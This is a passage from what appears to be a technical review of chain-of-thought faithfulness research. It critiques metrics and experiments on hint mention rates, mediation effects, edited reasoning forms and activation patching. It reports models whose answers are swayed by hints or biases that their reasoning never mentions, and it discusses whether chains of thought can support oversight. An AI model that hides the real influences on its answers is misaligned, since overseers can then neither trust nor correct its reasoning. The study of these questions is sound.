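| Grade-school mathematics | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On mathematics, the more capable model had the smaller indirect effect because, as Paul and colleagues noticed, GPT-4 often treated the inserted steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. As in the damage tests, the low score therefore partly measures the model's ability to catch errors.

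The indirect effect also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's was 15.3 points with its own reasoning and 2.6 points with GPT-4's. The paper calls the second figure a controlled indirect effect, a quantity that doesn't exist in Pearl's scheme. Because the score is a change in accuracy, answers that the inserted reasoning corrects offset answers that it spoils. The 2.6 points might therefore mean that ChatGPT ignored the reasoning or that the reasoning corrected nearly as many answers as it spoiled. One model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, had a negative indirect effect on the causal task.

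Paul and colleagues also suggested that training on human feedback makes models respond more to the problem than to the reasoning, but their own figures are mixed. On mathematics, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat fits the claim, with an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7. But ChatGPT, when given GPT-4's reasoning on the same task, had an indirect effect of 57.8 and a direct effect of 16.6.

### Reasoning that never mentions the hint

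Most research with hints has asked a different question, namely whether the reasoning admits to the hint. Turpin and colleagues began this work with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, they added text that favoured a particular answer and found that it swayed models whose reasoning never referred to it. Chen, Benton and colleagues used the same kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The usual score considers only the questions on which the hint changed the answer:

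$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{answers that switched to the hint, with reasoning that credits it}}{\text{answers that switched to the hint}}.$$

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, asked whether reasoning that fails this test can still transmit the hint's effect. They used three kinds of hint, each suggesting a random option other than the one the model had chosen without the hint. The first was a professor's opinion, and the second gave the suggested answer in metadata, as a line of XML code. The third put black squares beside the right option in the worked examples and beside the suggested answer in the question itself. They tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. When the answer switched, the reasoning did not credit the hint in roughly 80% or more of cases, and in nearly all cases when the hint was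 the metadata or the squares.

They then used chains that didn't mention the hint and measured the direct and indirect effects on the probability of the hinted answer. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three sets. Even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor, moving it to a prompt without the hint made the professor's answer more likely.

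The size of the indirect effect relative to the direct effect varied. For Gemma, the direct effect was clearly larger on two sets, and for Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger on two. The direct effect usually dominated with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer, so the model can adopt it and write a justification afterwards, while the squares are subtle enough to influence the reasoning first. This explanation is plausible, but the squares rarely changed the answer. On one set of 500 questions, they changed 27 of Gemma's answers and only 6 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama's, so the estimates for the squares rest on a few unusual questions.

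The pattern changed again in the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B. The metadata hint had negative indirect effects on both sets tested, so the reasoning the model wrote made the hinted answer less likely.

A positive indirect effect can't establish Zaman and Srivastava's conclusion that such reasoning is not purely post-hoc. Suppose the hint settles the answer and the model then writes an argument for it. The probability of the hinted answer might be 0.10 with neither the hint nor the argument, 0.80 with the hint alone, 0.70 with the argument alone and 0.80 with both. The indirect effect is 0.60, because the argument raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.70 when the hint is absent. But when the hint is present, the probability is 0.80 with or without the argument. To test for post-hoc reasoning, an experimenter needs the total effect minus the direct effect, which is zero here. Zaman and Srivastava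 define only the direct and indirect effects. Their method also can't distinguish a chain that argues for the hinted answer from one that merely states it at the end, since a model could copy the stated answer and ignore the argument.

They do establish a narrower claim, that the hint changed the content of the reasoning and that this content was enough to shift the answer without the hint.

### Sampling until the hint appears

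Reasoning might leave out a hint because it is a short summary of a complicated computation. In that case, Zaman and Srivastava argue, the model should mention the hint sooner or later if it writes enough versions. They sampled 128 chains per question. With n chains that switched to the hinted answer, c of which mention the hint, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

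averaged over questions. With the professor hint, Gemma reached almost 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata hint and the black squares, more attempts made little difference. They take the contrast between hints as evidence that the professor cases are incomplete reports, on the ground that occasional lucky mentions would produce similar growth for every hint.

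That inference doesn't hold if the starting rates are very different. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one mention. If each has a 0.5% chance, 16 attempts have an 8% chance, which looks flat on a graph. Gemma's single-attempt rates were similar, at 17 to 20% for the professor hint and below 1% for the metadata. The curves could therefore reflect only how often the model mentions each hint.

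The language model that judged whether each chain credited the hint, gpt-oss-20b, is a more serious problem. On 100 chains labeled by humans, it was right 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These rates correspond to 16 chains that credited the hint, of which the judge found 5, and 9 others that it wrongly marked as crediting it. Zaman and Srivastava worry mainly about the 11 it missed, because some of the chains they treat as silent about the hint may credit it. They repeated two of their other tests on chains without any hint-related words, and the trends held.

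The 9 false alarms matter more for faithful@k. They are about 11% of the chains that did not credit the hint. If these errors were independent, 16 attempts would produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time, even for a model that never credited the hint. The flat curves for metadata and black squares show that the error rate can't have been that high for every hint. Even so, a curve that approaches 0.9 with this judge is weak evidence that the model would eventually have credited the professor. GPT-4o, tested on the same 100 chains, had a precision of 80%.

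### Moving the reasoning a sentence at a time

Measuring the natural indirect effect involves swapping the whole chain of reasoning at once, so it doesn't show whether the influence comes from one bad step or builds up throughout. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) distinguished these possibilities by transplanting partial chains.

They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a hint that a professor endorsed a wrong answer, and sampled 100 responses to each version. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence below the question, with the hint removed, and had the model finish the response 100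 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the chain.

The more of the chain Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The model could notice a bad step and go back at any point, but it didn't immediately do so. They call this "nudged reasoning". In their account, the hint biases many small decisions about which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of direction in these models, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint.

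The build-up shows that the text can lead a model that isn't given the hint to the hinted answer. It is weaker evidence that the hint biased the text. The experimenters chose each chain because it ended in the hinted answer, and a chain that reached the same wrong answer without any hint would probably show a similar rise. Comparing the two kinds of chain would show how much of the rise comes from the hint. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence of the hint's effect on the text, because it comes from a direct comparison of hinted and unhinted text.

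Macar and colleagues also argue that models don't simply adopt a hint and rationalise it, because hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. This supports the view that models generally do reason, but the 40 chains come from the minority of cases in which the hint changed the answer.

Macar and colleagues also applied mediation analysis to the effect of a candidate's apparent gender and ethnicity on hiring decisions, an influence that reasoning almost never mentions. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a gender and ethnicity. The researchers grouped the sentences in its reasoning by meaning, then used a regression to estimate how much of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men the presence of these sentences accounted for. The average over eight résumés was 77.5%, and the mediation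 was statistically significant for five of them. This figure comes from observed text, not an intervention, so it could be inflated by sentences that predict the decision but barely affect it. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the example of "Therefore, the answer is no", which predicts the decision almost perfectly but has a minuscule effect on it. They measured the causal effects of sentences separately, by resampling.

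### Does the reasoning have to name the cause?

Suppose a model rejects a job candidate because of the candidate's name, but writes in its reasoning that the candidate is overqualified. The bias may have affected the decision entirely through that sentence. If so, a mediation test would correctly show that the answer depends strongly on the reasoning, but a manager who read the reasoning would not learn that the name mattered.

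The best argument for requiring a model's reasoning to mention what influenced its answer is that people read the reasoning to learn about those influences, and they can't correct an influence they can't see. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. They would keep using it to communicate, but they want causal checks such as activation patching before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

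Training can also create unmentioned shortcuts. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints, while its rate of mentioning them stayed low and unstable. A test for mentions would detect this failure as soon as the shortcut appeared, but someone reading the reasoning would miss it.

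Zaman and Srivastava reply that no short text can list every factor in a computation spread across a whole network. If reasoning accurately describes part of the process but leaves out the hint, they call it incomplete rather than unfaithful. The mention test can also wrongly pass reasoning that credits a hint that did not drive the decision. They worry that training models to pass the test will teach them to mention artificial hints without making them more transparent about anything else.

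The evaluation organisation METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning, rather than as an account of the model's reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that what matters for oversight is whether the text contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, and its experiments suggest that it might.

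The mention rate measures how often the reasoning text acknowledges an influence, while the indirect effect measures how much that influence changes the answer by changing the text. Either can be high while the other is low. A model can write that it is following the professor but take the answer straight from the prompt, or it can build a biased argument without naming the professor and then follow that argument. A low mention rate is therefore not evidence that the model bypassed its reasoning, and a large indirect effect doesn't mean the reasoning is a complete explanation of the answer. Only the text's effect on the answer is relevant to whether the answer depends on the intermediate step.

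Newer models mention hints much more often, but how often a model mentions a hint still doesn't show whether the hint affected the answer through the reasoning or directly from the prompt. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. They note that this is only one aspect of faithfulness. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had swayed in twelve open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its visible answer, and in only 11.8% the model acknowledged it in neither.

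Mention rates also depend heavily on the method for deciding what counts as a mention. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude Sonnet judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of the cases in which a model had deferred to a user's stated opinion, while an automatic pipeline gave a rate of 97.3% for the same type of hint. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a wrapper around a model achieves a mention rate of 1 by construction, provided the model's responses are deterministic and a second model correctly detects whether each explanation credits the hint. Researchers still use the rate as a general measure of faithfulness, as *CRoS* (2026) does. Its version is more careful than most because it uses open-ended questions that the model first answers correctly, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

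When a model writes the hint down in its reasoning, an experimenter can test whether that mention affects the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes the hint's value in either the prompt or the reasoning and compares how strongly the answer responds to each change. If the answer changes with the copy in the prompt but not with the copy in the reasoning, the model reported the hint but used its value directly from the prompt.

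## Editing a step so that it implies a known new answer

With a known-target edit, researchers work out the answer the edit implies before the test and give credit only for that answer. For example, if they flip the third item of the chemistry rubric, a model that relies on the rubric should change its answer from 7 to 10. If it answers 8, the edit has affected the answer but hasn't produced the one it implies. A count of changed answers would treat 8 and 10 alike.

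Answers often change for reasons unrelated to an edit's content. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They edited the question rather than the reasoning, but a model this sensitive to wording will probably also change some answers when someone edits its rubric. Counting only changes to the answer the edit implies excludes most of these accidental changes. For example, four items worth 2, 2, 3 and 3 points have nine possible totals, so a model that moved at random from 7 to another total would land on 10 one time in eight.

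### The protocol and its scores

Somov and colleagues built a protocol on this idea in *Breaking the Chain*. The model first receives the input, fills in a form $\hat m$ and gives an answer $\hat y$. The experimenters change the form to $m^*$ and use the decision function C to calculate the answer that $m^*$ implies. They then give the model the same input again, followed by the edited form as though the model had just written it, and end the text at the words "Final grade (0-8):". The model adds only its new answer, $\hat y^*$, so it cannot write an objection to the edit or redo the form.

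They score the two answers separately and together, where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't:

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = C(\hat m_i)\big], \qquad F_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^* = C(m_i^*)\big],$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = C(\hat m_i)\ \text{and}\ \hat y_i^* = C(m_i^*)\big], \qquad \Delta = F_{\text{ID}} - F_{\text{Strong}}.$$

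The original form is called in-distribution (ID) because the model wrote it, and the edited form is called out-of-distribution (OOD) because the model might never have written it. $F_{\text{ID}}$ measures self-consistency. The gap Δ is the share of items on which the model's answer agreed with the original form but not with the edited one.

Suppose a model grades four students, and each form implies 7 before the edit and 10 after it:

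| Student | Grade before | Grade after | Agrees before | Agrees after | Agrees both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | no | yes | no |

Here $F_{\text{ID}}$ is 0.75, $F_{\text{OOD}}$ is 0.50, $F_{\text{Strong}}$ is 0.25 and the gap is 0.50. A count of changed answers would give 0.75, because it would include the 9. Students 2 and 3 add equally to the gap, although the model may have ignored the form for one and added it up wrongly for the other. Somov and colleagues separate these failures by having a tool do the addition.

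Student 4 is a problem for $F_{\text{Strong}}$ because the model followed the edited form exactly but gets no point, due to an earlier addition error. $F_{\text{OOD}}$ more directly measures whether the answer follows the form when someone changes it, as long as the edited form implies an answer different from the one the model gave before.

The gap also can't be larger than $F_{\text{ID}}$, so an inconsistent model can have a small gap because it had little consistency to lose. On chemistry grading, Falcon-3 7B fell from 0.76 to 0.55 and Llama-3.2 3B from 0.28 to 0.05, so their gaps are nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.23. But the ratio $F_{\text{Strong}}/F_{\text{ID}}$ shows that Falcon stayed consistent on 72% of the items where it had been consistent before, and Llama on only 18%.

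### Four tasks and two kinds of edit

Somov and colleagues chose four tasks in which a fixed rule connects the intermediate step to the answer. In RiceChem, the model marks a university chemistry answer against a true/false checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In AVeriTeC, it fact-checks a claim by answering a list of yes/no questions, then gives a verdict of supported or refuted. In TabFact, it checks a claim about a table by writing a query in a small formal language, with operations such as filtering and counting rows, then gives the query's result. In CRUXEval, it reads a short Python function, lists the value of each variable line by line, and gives the function's return value.

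Only the two checklists determine the answer without further use of the input, as the rubric does. A query must be run on the table, and a code trace needs the last line of the code, so the decision function in these cases is really C(m, x). In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to x and returns double the result. Called with 3, it sets y to 4 and returns 8. The experimenters changed the trace to y = 7, which implies 14. To reach 14, the model must take the doubling from the source code but disregard the line just above it, which makes y equal to 4.

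If the model's form matched the dataset's reference form, the experimenters made a counterfactual edit that introduced an error, such as flipping one true item to false. If it didn't match, they made a correction by replacing it with the reference form. In one case, Qwen-3 8B gave a weak chemistry answer a 6. The reference form had two true items, and after the correction the model answered 2. Somov and colleagues rightly present this as a success, but they describe the original form as supporting a 6 when it had only four true items. The model was inconsistent before the edit and consistent after it, like student 4, so the example counts toward $F_{\text{OOD}}$ and against $F_{\text{Strong}}$.

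### What the models did

The twelve models come from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families and range from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. For six of them, this table gives $F_{\text{ID}}$ / $F_{\text{OOD}}$ / $F_{\text{Strong}}$ under the standard instructions:

| Model | Chemistry grading | Fact-checking | Table queries | Code traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.44 / 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.11 / 0.35 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.26 / 0.13 |
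| Falcon-3 3B | 0.43 / 0.40 / 0.25 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.19 / 0.42 / 0.09 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92 / 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.21 | 0.48 / 0.22 / 0.16 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 / 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.46 / 0.15 | 0.46 / 0.34 / 0.29 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63 / 0.71 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.41 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.49 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.77 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.16 / 0.15 |

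Averaged over all twelve models, $F_{\text{ID}}$ was 0.63 on grading and 0.70 on fact-checking, and $F_{\text{Strong}}$ was 0.46 on both. Somov and colleagues conclude that models' answers are consistent with their own forms but often fail to change after a form is edited. They therefore describe the forms as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

Part of that gap is guaranteed, because a model can't pass both tests more often than it passes either one. $F_{\text{OOD}}$ can exceed the score before the edit, and its results are more varied. Llama-3.1 70B scored 0.70 on grading before the edit and 0.77 after it, so it followed the edited forms more often than its own, although its 0.64 on both tests together suggests a small loss. In contrast, Qwen3-235B agreed with its own code traces 74% of the time and with the edited ones 16% of the time, which is a large drop on any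 of the scores.

The results for table queries don't fit the conclusion. All six models' answers matched the edited query more often than the model's own query, and Qwen-3 4B's did so twice as often. This is probably because many of the model-written queries didn't run or didn't express the intended operation, while the experimenters' queries were valid. Low self-consistency on this task therefore reflects trouble writing queries as much as a lack of reliance on them.

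Larger models did better on grading and worse on code. In the Qwen family, the share of initially consistent grades that stayed consistent rose from 39% at 1.7 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion. On code traces, the corresponding share fell from 50% to 20%, though it was 55% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Somov and colleagues also found that on edits to correct traces, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models scored well below much smaller Llama and Falcon models.

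Their explanation is that a capable model can compute a short function internally, so it doesn't need the trace. The grade is harder to compute this way because it is a count of rubric items, which the model would have to judge all at once. The accuracy figures support this. Without a form, eleven of the models gave the right chemistry grade only 27% of the time on average. On fact-checking, they were right 82% of the time without the checklist and 61% with it, so answering directly was more accurate. As models grow, they get better both at following a form and at answering without one, and which improvement matters more depends on the task.

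Another difference between the tasks could produce the same pattern. The edit y = 7 contradicts a line of code that the model can check exactly, whereas a flipped rubric item contradicts a judgement about a paragraph of prose. A larger model might read the trace, detect the error and correct it. It would then answer 8, as would a model that never used the trace, and we can't distinguish the two cases because the model can only write the final answer.

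Qwen3-235B's fact-checking scores probably arose because many of its outputs could not be read as verdicts, which the protocol counts as failures to follow the form. Its accuracy was only 40% on a choice between two verdicts. With the most forceful instructions to follow the form, accuracy fell to zero and self-consistency was 0.01. A model that gave either verdict at random would do far better than that.

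### When there are only two possible answers

Checking for a known new answer protects against counting accidental changes only if there are several other possible answers. When the only verdicts are "supported" and "refuted", any changed answer matches the target, so the strict test is equivalent to counting changed answers. This affects the fact-checking and table-query tasks, which make up half of the benchmark.

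Chance agreement also distorts the scores. A model that chose each verdict by coin toss would have an $F_{\text{ID}}$ of 0.50, an $F_{\text{OOD}}$ of 0.50 and an $F_{\text{Strong}}$ of 0.25, which gives a gap of 0.25. The average gap of the twelve models on fact-checking was 0.24. Their average self-consistency was 0.70, so they weren't choosing at random, but a gap of 0.24 can't establish that they used a form and then abandoned it. Uniform guessing on a nine-point grade scale would produce a gap of only about 0.10, so gaps on different tasks aren't comparable either.

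A model that always answers "supported" distorts the scores in another way. If 80% of its forms imply that verdict and every edit reverses the implication, it scores 0.80 before the edit, 0.20 after it, and 0 when its answer must match the implied verdict both times. Bentham and colleagues found the same kind of bias in small models that preferred one letter in multiple-choice tests, and corrected for it by measuring the preference directly.

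The standard correction rescales a score so that chance agreement p becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$F_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{F - p}{1 - p}.$$

Setting p = 0.5 lowers Falcon-3 3B's post-edit fact-checking score from 0.85 to 0.70 and Qwen-3 8B's from 0.41 to −0.18. A negative score means the model gave the implied verdict less often than random guessing would, as expected if it tends to keep its original verdict.

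The phi coefficient, one of the measures that Yang and colleagues examine, makes that tendency easier to see. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of items with answer a before the edit and b after it, coded 1 and 0, and let a dot mark a sum over that position:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00} - p_{10}\,p_{01}}{\sqrt{p_{1\cdot}\;p_{0\cdot}\;p_{\cdot 1}\;p_{\cdot 0}}}.$$

If every edit reverses the implied verdict, φ is −1 for a model that always follows the form, 1 for a model that never does, and 0 for a model whose answers before and after the edit are unrelated. φ is undefined for a model that gives the same verdict every time, which at least makes the problem easy to notice.

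A reversal alone does not show that the content of the edit caused it. To test this, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the targeted edit with a harmless one of similar length. For a two-way verdict, that means rewording the checklist without changing any entry and measuring how often the answer still flips. They also recommend comparing probabilities as well as final answers.

Experimenters also have to check that each edit changes the implied answer, because correcting a model's mistakes may leave it the same. If a model has marked a false rubric item true and a true item of equal weight false, correcting both leaves the implied grade unchanged, so a model that ignores the corrections still passes the test. This can happen often when there are only two possible verdicts.

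### Counterfactual edits and corrections

Somov and colleagues found that models generally change a right answer to match a counterfactual edit more readily than they change a wrong answer to match a correction. People edit forms mainly to fix mistakes, so if this is a general property of models, a teacher who corrects a form may not see the grade change as expected.

The weakness of this comparison is that the two groups contain different items. Counterfactual edits were made only to forms the model had filled in correctly, and corrections only to forms it had filled in incorrectly. Suppose a model follows any edit 80% of the time on easy forms and 50% of the time on hard ones. If it fills in all the easy forms correctly and all the hard ones incorrectly, it will follow 80% of counterfactual edits and 50% of corrections, even though the direction of the edit made no difference.

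The edits also differed in size. A counterfactual edit to a checklist flips one entry and moves the grade by one point. A correction changes every mistaken entry, and in the example with the weak answer it changed two entries and moved the grade from 6 to 2. A model that relies partly on its form and partly on its direct reading of the student's answer would be more likely to make the smaller change. Self-consistency is another possible source of bias, because a model that misreads a student's answer may also be more likely to give a grade that doesn't match its form. $F_{\text{Strong}}$ then counts the item as a failure regardless of what the model does after the correction.

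Models are usually more confident on items they get right, so they should be less likely to follow a false edit on those items. If they follow it anyway, selection may have made the measured asymmetry smaller than the true one.

A fairer test would make both kinds of edit on the same forms. For a form with one mistake, one run would correct it, and another would add a second mistake that moves the implied grade by the same amount. If the model follows the added mistake more often than the correction, the difficulty of the item can't be the reason. Until someone runs that comparison, the asymmetry is a real difference between two groups of items, but the direction of the edit is only one possible cause.

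### How far this carries over to free-form reasoning

Written arithmetic comes closest to the structured tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced one intermediate number in models' working for multiplication and for dynamic programming, a method that builds an answer from a table of smaller results. The later steps and the final result usually changed as the new number implied.

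Ordinary reasoning is harder to test because it often contains its conclusion, which the model can copy. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems but with a wrong answer on the final line. Most models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line 63% to 100% of the time. A 14-billion-parameter model followed it 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model about 1%.

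When Garcia corrupted the last third of the solution, a 3-billion-parameter model lost 76 points of accuracy if the solution ended with a stated answer and 4 points if it didn't. Testing only with the answer line would have made the last reasoning steps look vital, when the model was mostly reading the answer from that line.

A model can't copy its answer from the chemistry form, because the number 6 doesn't appear in a form with six true items. With the table queries, a model could sometimes match the expected result by copying the last word, because each query has to end in "=True" or "=False". For free-form reasoning, it is safer to change a premise or an intermediate value and let the model draw the conclusion.

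A model that is free to keep writing can also reject the edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and other disruptions into the reasoning of nine models, then sampled eight continuations of each altered chain. In most settings, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly all problems. Larger models recovered more often, and phrases of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" helped models recover. The experiments used only problems that every model had already solved, so recovery was always possible.

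If answers are scored by whether they match the one the planted step implies, a model that disputes the step in writing would seem to ignore its reasoning, as in the damage tests. Under the structured protocol, the model can't raise such objections because it must answer immediately. The protocol's results are best taken as evidence about models that have to act on a finished form, and they provide little evidence about models that can still dispute its contents.

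### Scoring a model that can object

Two studies let the model continue and classify how it responds to the inserted text. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions about graduate-level science and general knowledge. They edited each thinking draft, their term for a reasoning model's private working, by inserting a step that restates the options incorrectly. In one version, the step shifts the labels so that A becomes B and B becomes C, and a model that had chosen A should now choose B. In the other, the step corrupts the content of the chosen option, and the model should choose a different option.

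A language model then judged whether the draft openly corrected the inserted step or followed it. A draft that corrected the step passed if it kept its original conclusion, and any other draft passed only if it reached the conclusion that the step implies. This rule distinguishes drafts that openly correct the step from those that silently ignore it, which a score based only on the final answer can't do.

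Only the label shift has a single known target, since "something else" covers several options. This stricter criterion may partly explain why all six models did worse with shifted labels than with a corrupted option on both sets of questions when the inserted step read as ordinary forward reasoning. On the science questions, they passed 29 to 46% of the time with shifted labels and 48 to 57% with a corrupted option. Models may also find one kind of error easier to catch. Presenting the same step as a change of mind raised most scores, especially those for shifted labels.

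Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran a larger test, with 7,186 problems and twelve open reasoning models. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a subtly flawed argument for one particular wrong answer. The experimenters put it at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue. The score combines three conditions, each worth 1 or 0, where o is the ordinary response and o′ the response after the planted argument:

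$$\text{RF}(o, o') = \chi(o)\,\chi(o')\,\kappa(o, o').$$

The coherence condition χ is 1 if the reasoning, the explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or if the response openly justifies any change. The influence condition κ is 1 if the planted argument changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. Han and colleagues count only cases where the planted argument opposes the model's original conclusion. This contrast precondition removes items that a model could pass by ignoring the edit. Corrections to a checklist need the same safeguard. Because the precondition depends on each model's original conclusions, each model was scored on a slightly different set of items. It excluded about a quarter of the items overall and more than half of those that asked whether a research paper should be accepted.

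About half of the responses passed. The rate was 70% on legal questions but 28% on mathematics and 24% on code, where models often returned to the right answer without mentioning the flaw. Han and colleagues attribute this to how strict these tasks are, since an error has to be fixed somewhere before the solution can work. Similarly, in the results on code traces, models that could calculate the answer themselves tended not to follow an edited trace.

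The formula doesn't make full use of the known target, because each planted argument supports one specific wrong answer but κ accepts any change. Suppose a model explains exactly what is wrong with the planted argument and then returns to its original conclusion. Xiong and colleagues would pass that response, but the formula as written counts it as a failure because the reasoning still supports the original answer and the answer hasn't changed.

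Most of the failures came from incoherence after the planted argument, not from a lack of influence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5%, against 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and it often broke off right after the planted text and reasoned in a different direction. It handled an argument it was supposed to have written poorly, but its answer may still have depended completely on the new reasoning it then wrote. The low score therefore doesn't show that its answer was independent of its reasoning.

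Xiong and colleagues also edited the conclusions of finished drafts, a method closer to the checklist protocol. They measured consistency, which is how often the final answer matched the edited conclusion, and "draft reliance", which is how often the answer stayed the same whether or not the model wrote an explanation before answering. On the science questions, QwQ-32B had the highest draft reliance, at 84%, and the lowest consistency, at 20%. These results are compatible because draft reliance only compares two answers given after the same draft. A model that ignored every draft and always gave the same answer would have 100% draft reliance, so the measure doesn't capture causal reliance.

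The low consistency is not clear evidence of bypass either. In one version of the edit, the experimenters added a sentence declaring a different answer correct but left all the earlier reasoning in place. A model that kept its original answer may have been following the rest of the draft. On the science questions, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model matched such a bare declaration 17% of the time and a reasoned alternative 43% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version matched the bare declaration more often, at 23% against 20%, and the difference grew to 77% against 39% when it had to answer at once. A stated conclusion influences small models, as it did in Garcia's experiments, while larger ones seem to follow it more often when the earlier steps support it.

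## Intervening inside the model, on activations and weights

The tests so far change text and then check the answer. Some researchers object that this shows only how a model behaves, while reliance concerns how it computes its answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, call the usual edits to written reasoning "inherently flawed". Deleting a fact from the text doesn't delete it from the model's weights, so the model may recall the fact and answer as before. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane add that a changed answer is also ambiguous, since the model may be re-reading a transcript that no longer makes sense.

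Despite these two points, text edits can still test whether an answer relies on the written steps. If a model recalls a deleted fact and keeps its answer, the answer didn't depend on the text, even though the text may have described the model's knowledge correctly. A model that re-reads an edited step and changes its answer has relied on that step. But text edits can't show which parts of the network carry a step's content, or what knowledge the model uses when it writes no reasoning, so researchers have to change activations or weights to find out.

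### How activation patching works

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Attention lets each token read from the vectors of earlier tokens. Activation patching overwrites one or more of these vectors during a run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a question about landmarks:

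1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether "Paris" has gained on "Rome" as the next word.
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

If "Paris" becomes more likely, the overwritten activation carried information about the landmark. The first prompt determines what the experiment can find. If that prompt were an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, the experiment would instead locate where the model represents the language of the text.

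The direction of the transplant also affects what it tests. Moving an activation from a corrupted run into a good one tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer, while moving one from a good run into a corrupted one tests whether it is enough to repair the answer. If an answer requires two components, corrupting either one spoils the answer, but repairing only one in a run where both are corrupted doesn't restore it.

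Most tests of reliance put something wrong into a good run. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) goes the other way and copies activations from reasoning tokens into a run in which the model answers directly. If p is the probability of the direct answer before the patch and p̃ the probability afterwards, the patch effect is

$$\text{PE} = \frac{p - \tilde p}{\tilde p},$$

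so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 scores 3. A high score means that the reasoning's activations can move a direct answer. It doesn't follow that the model needed them when it answered after reasoning.

The choice of layer can hide an effect. A patch at layer 20 changes only the information that later tokens receive above that layer. If they already received the content of a step at layer 10, the patch does nothing, even though the answer depends on that step.

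### The CoT Mediation Index

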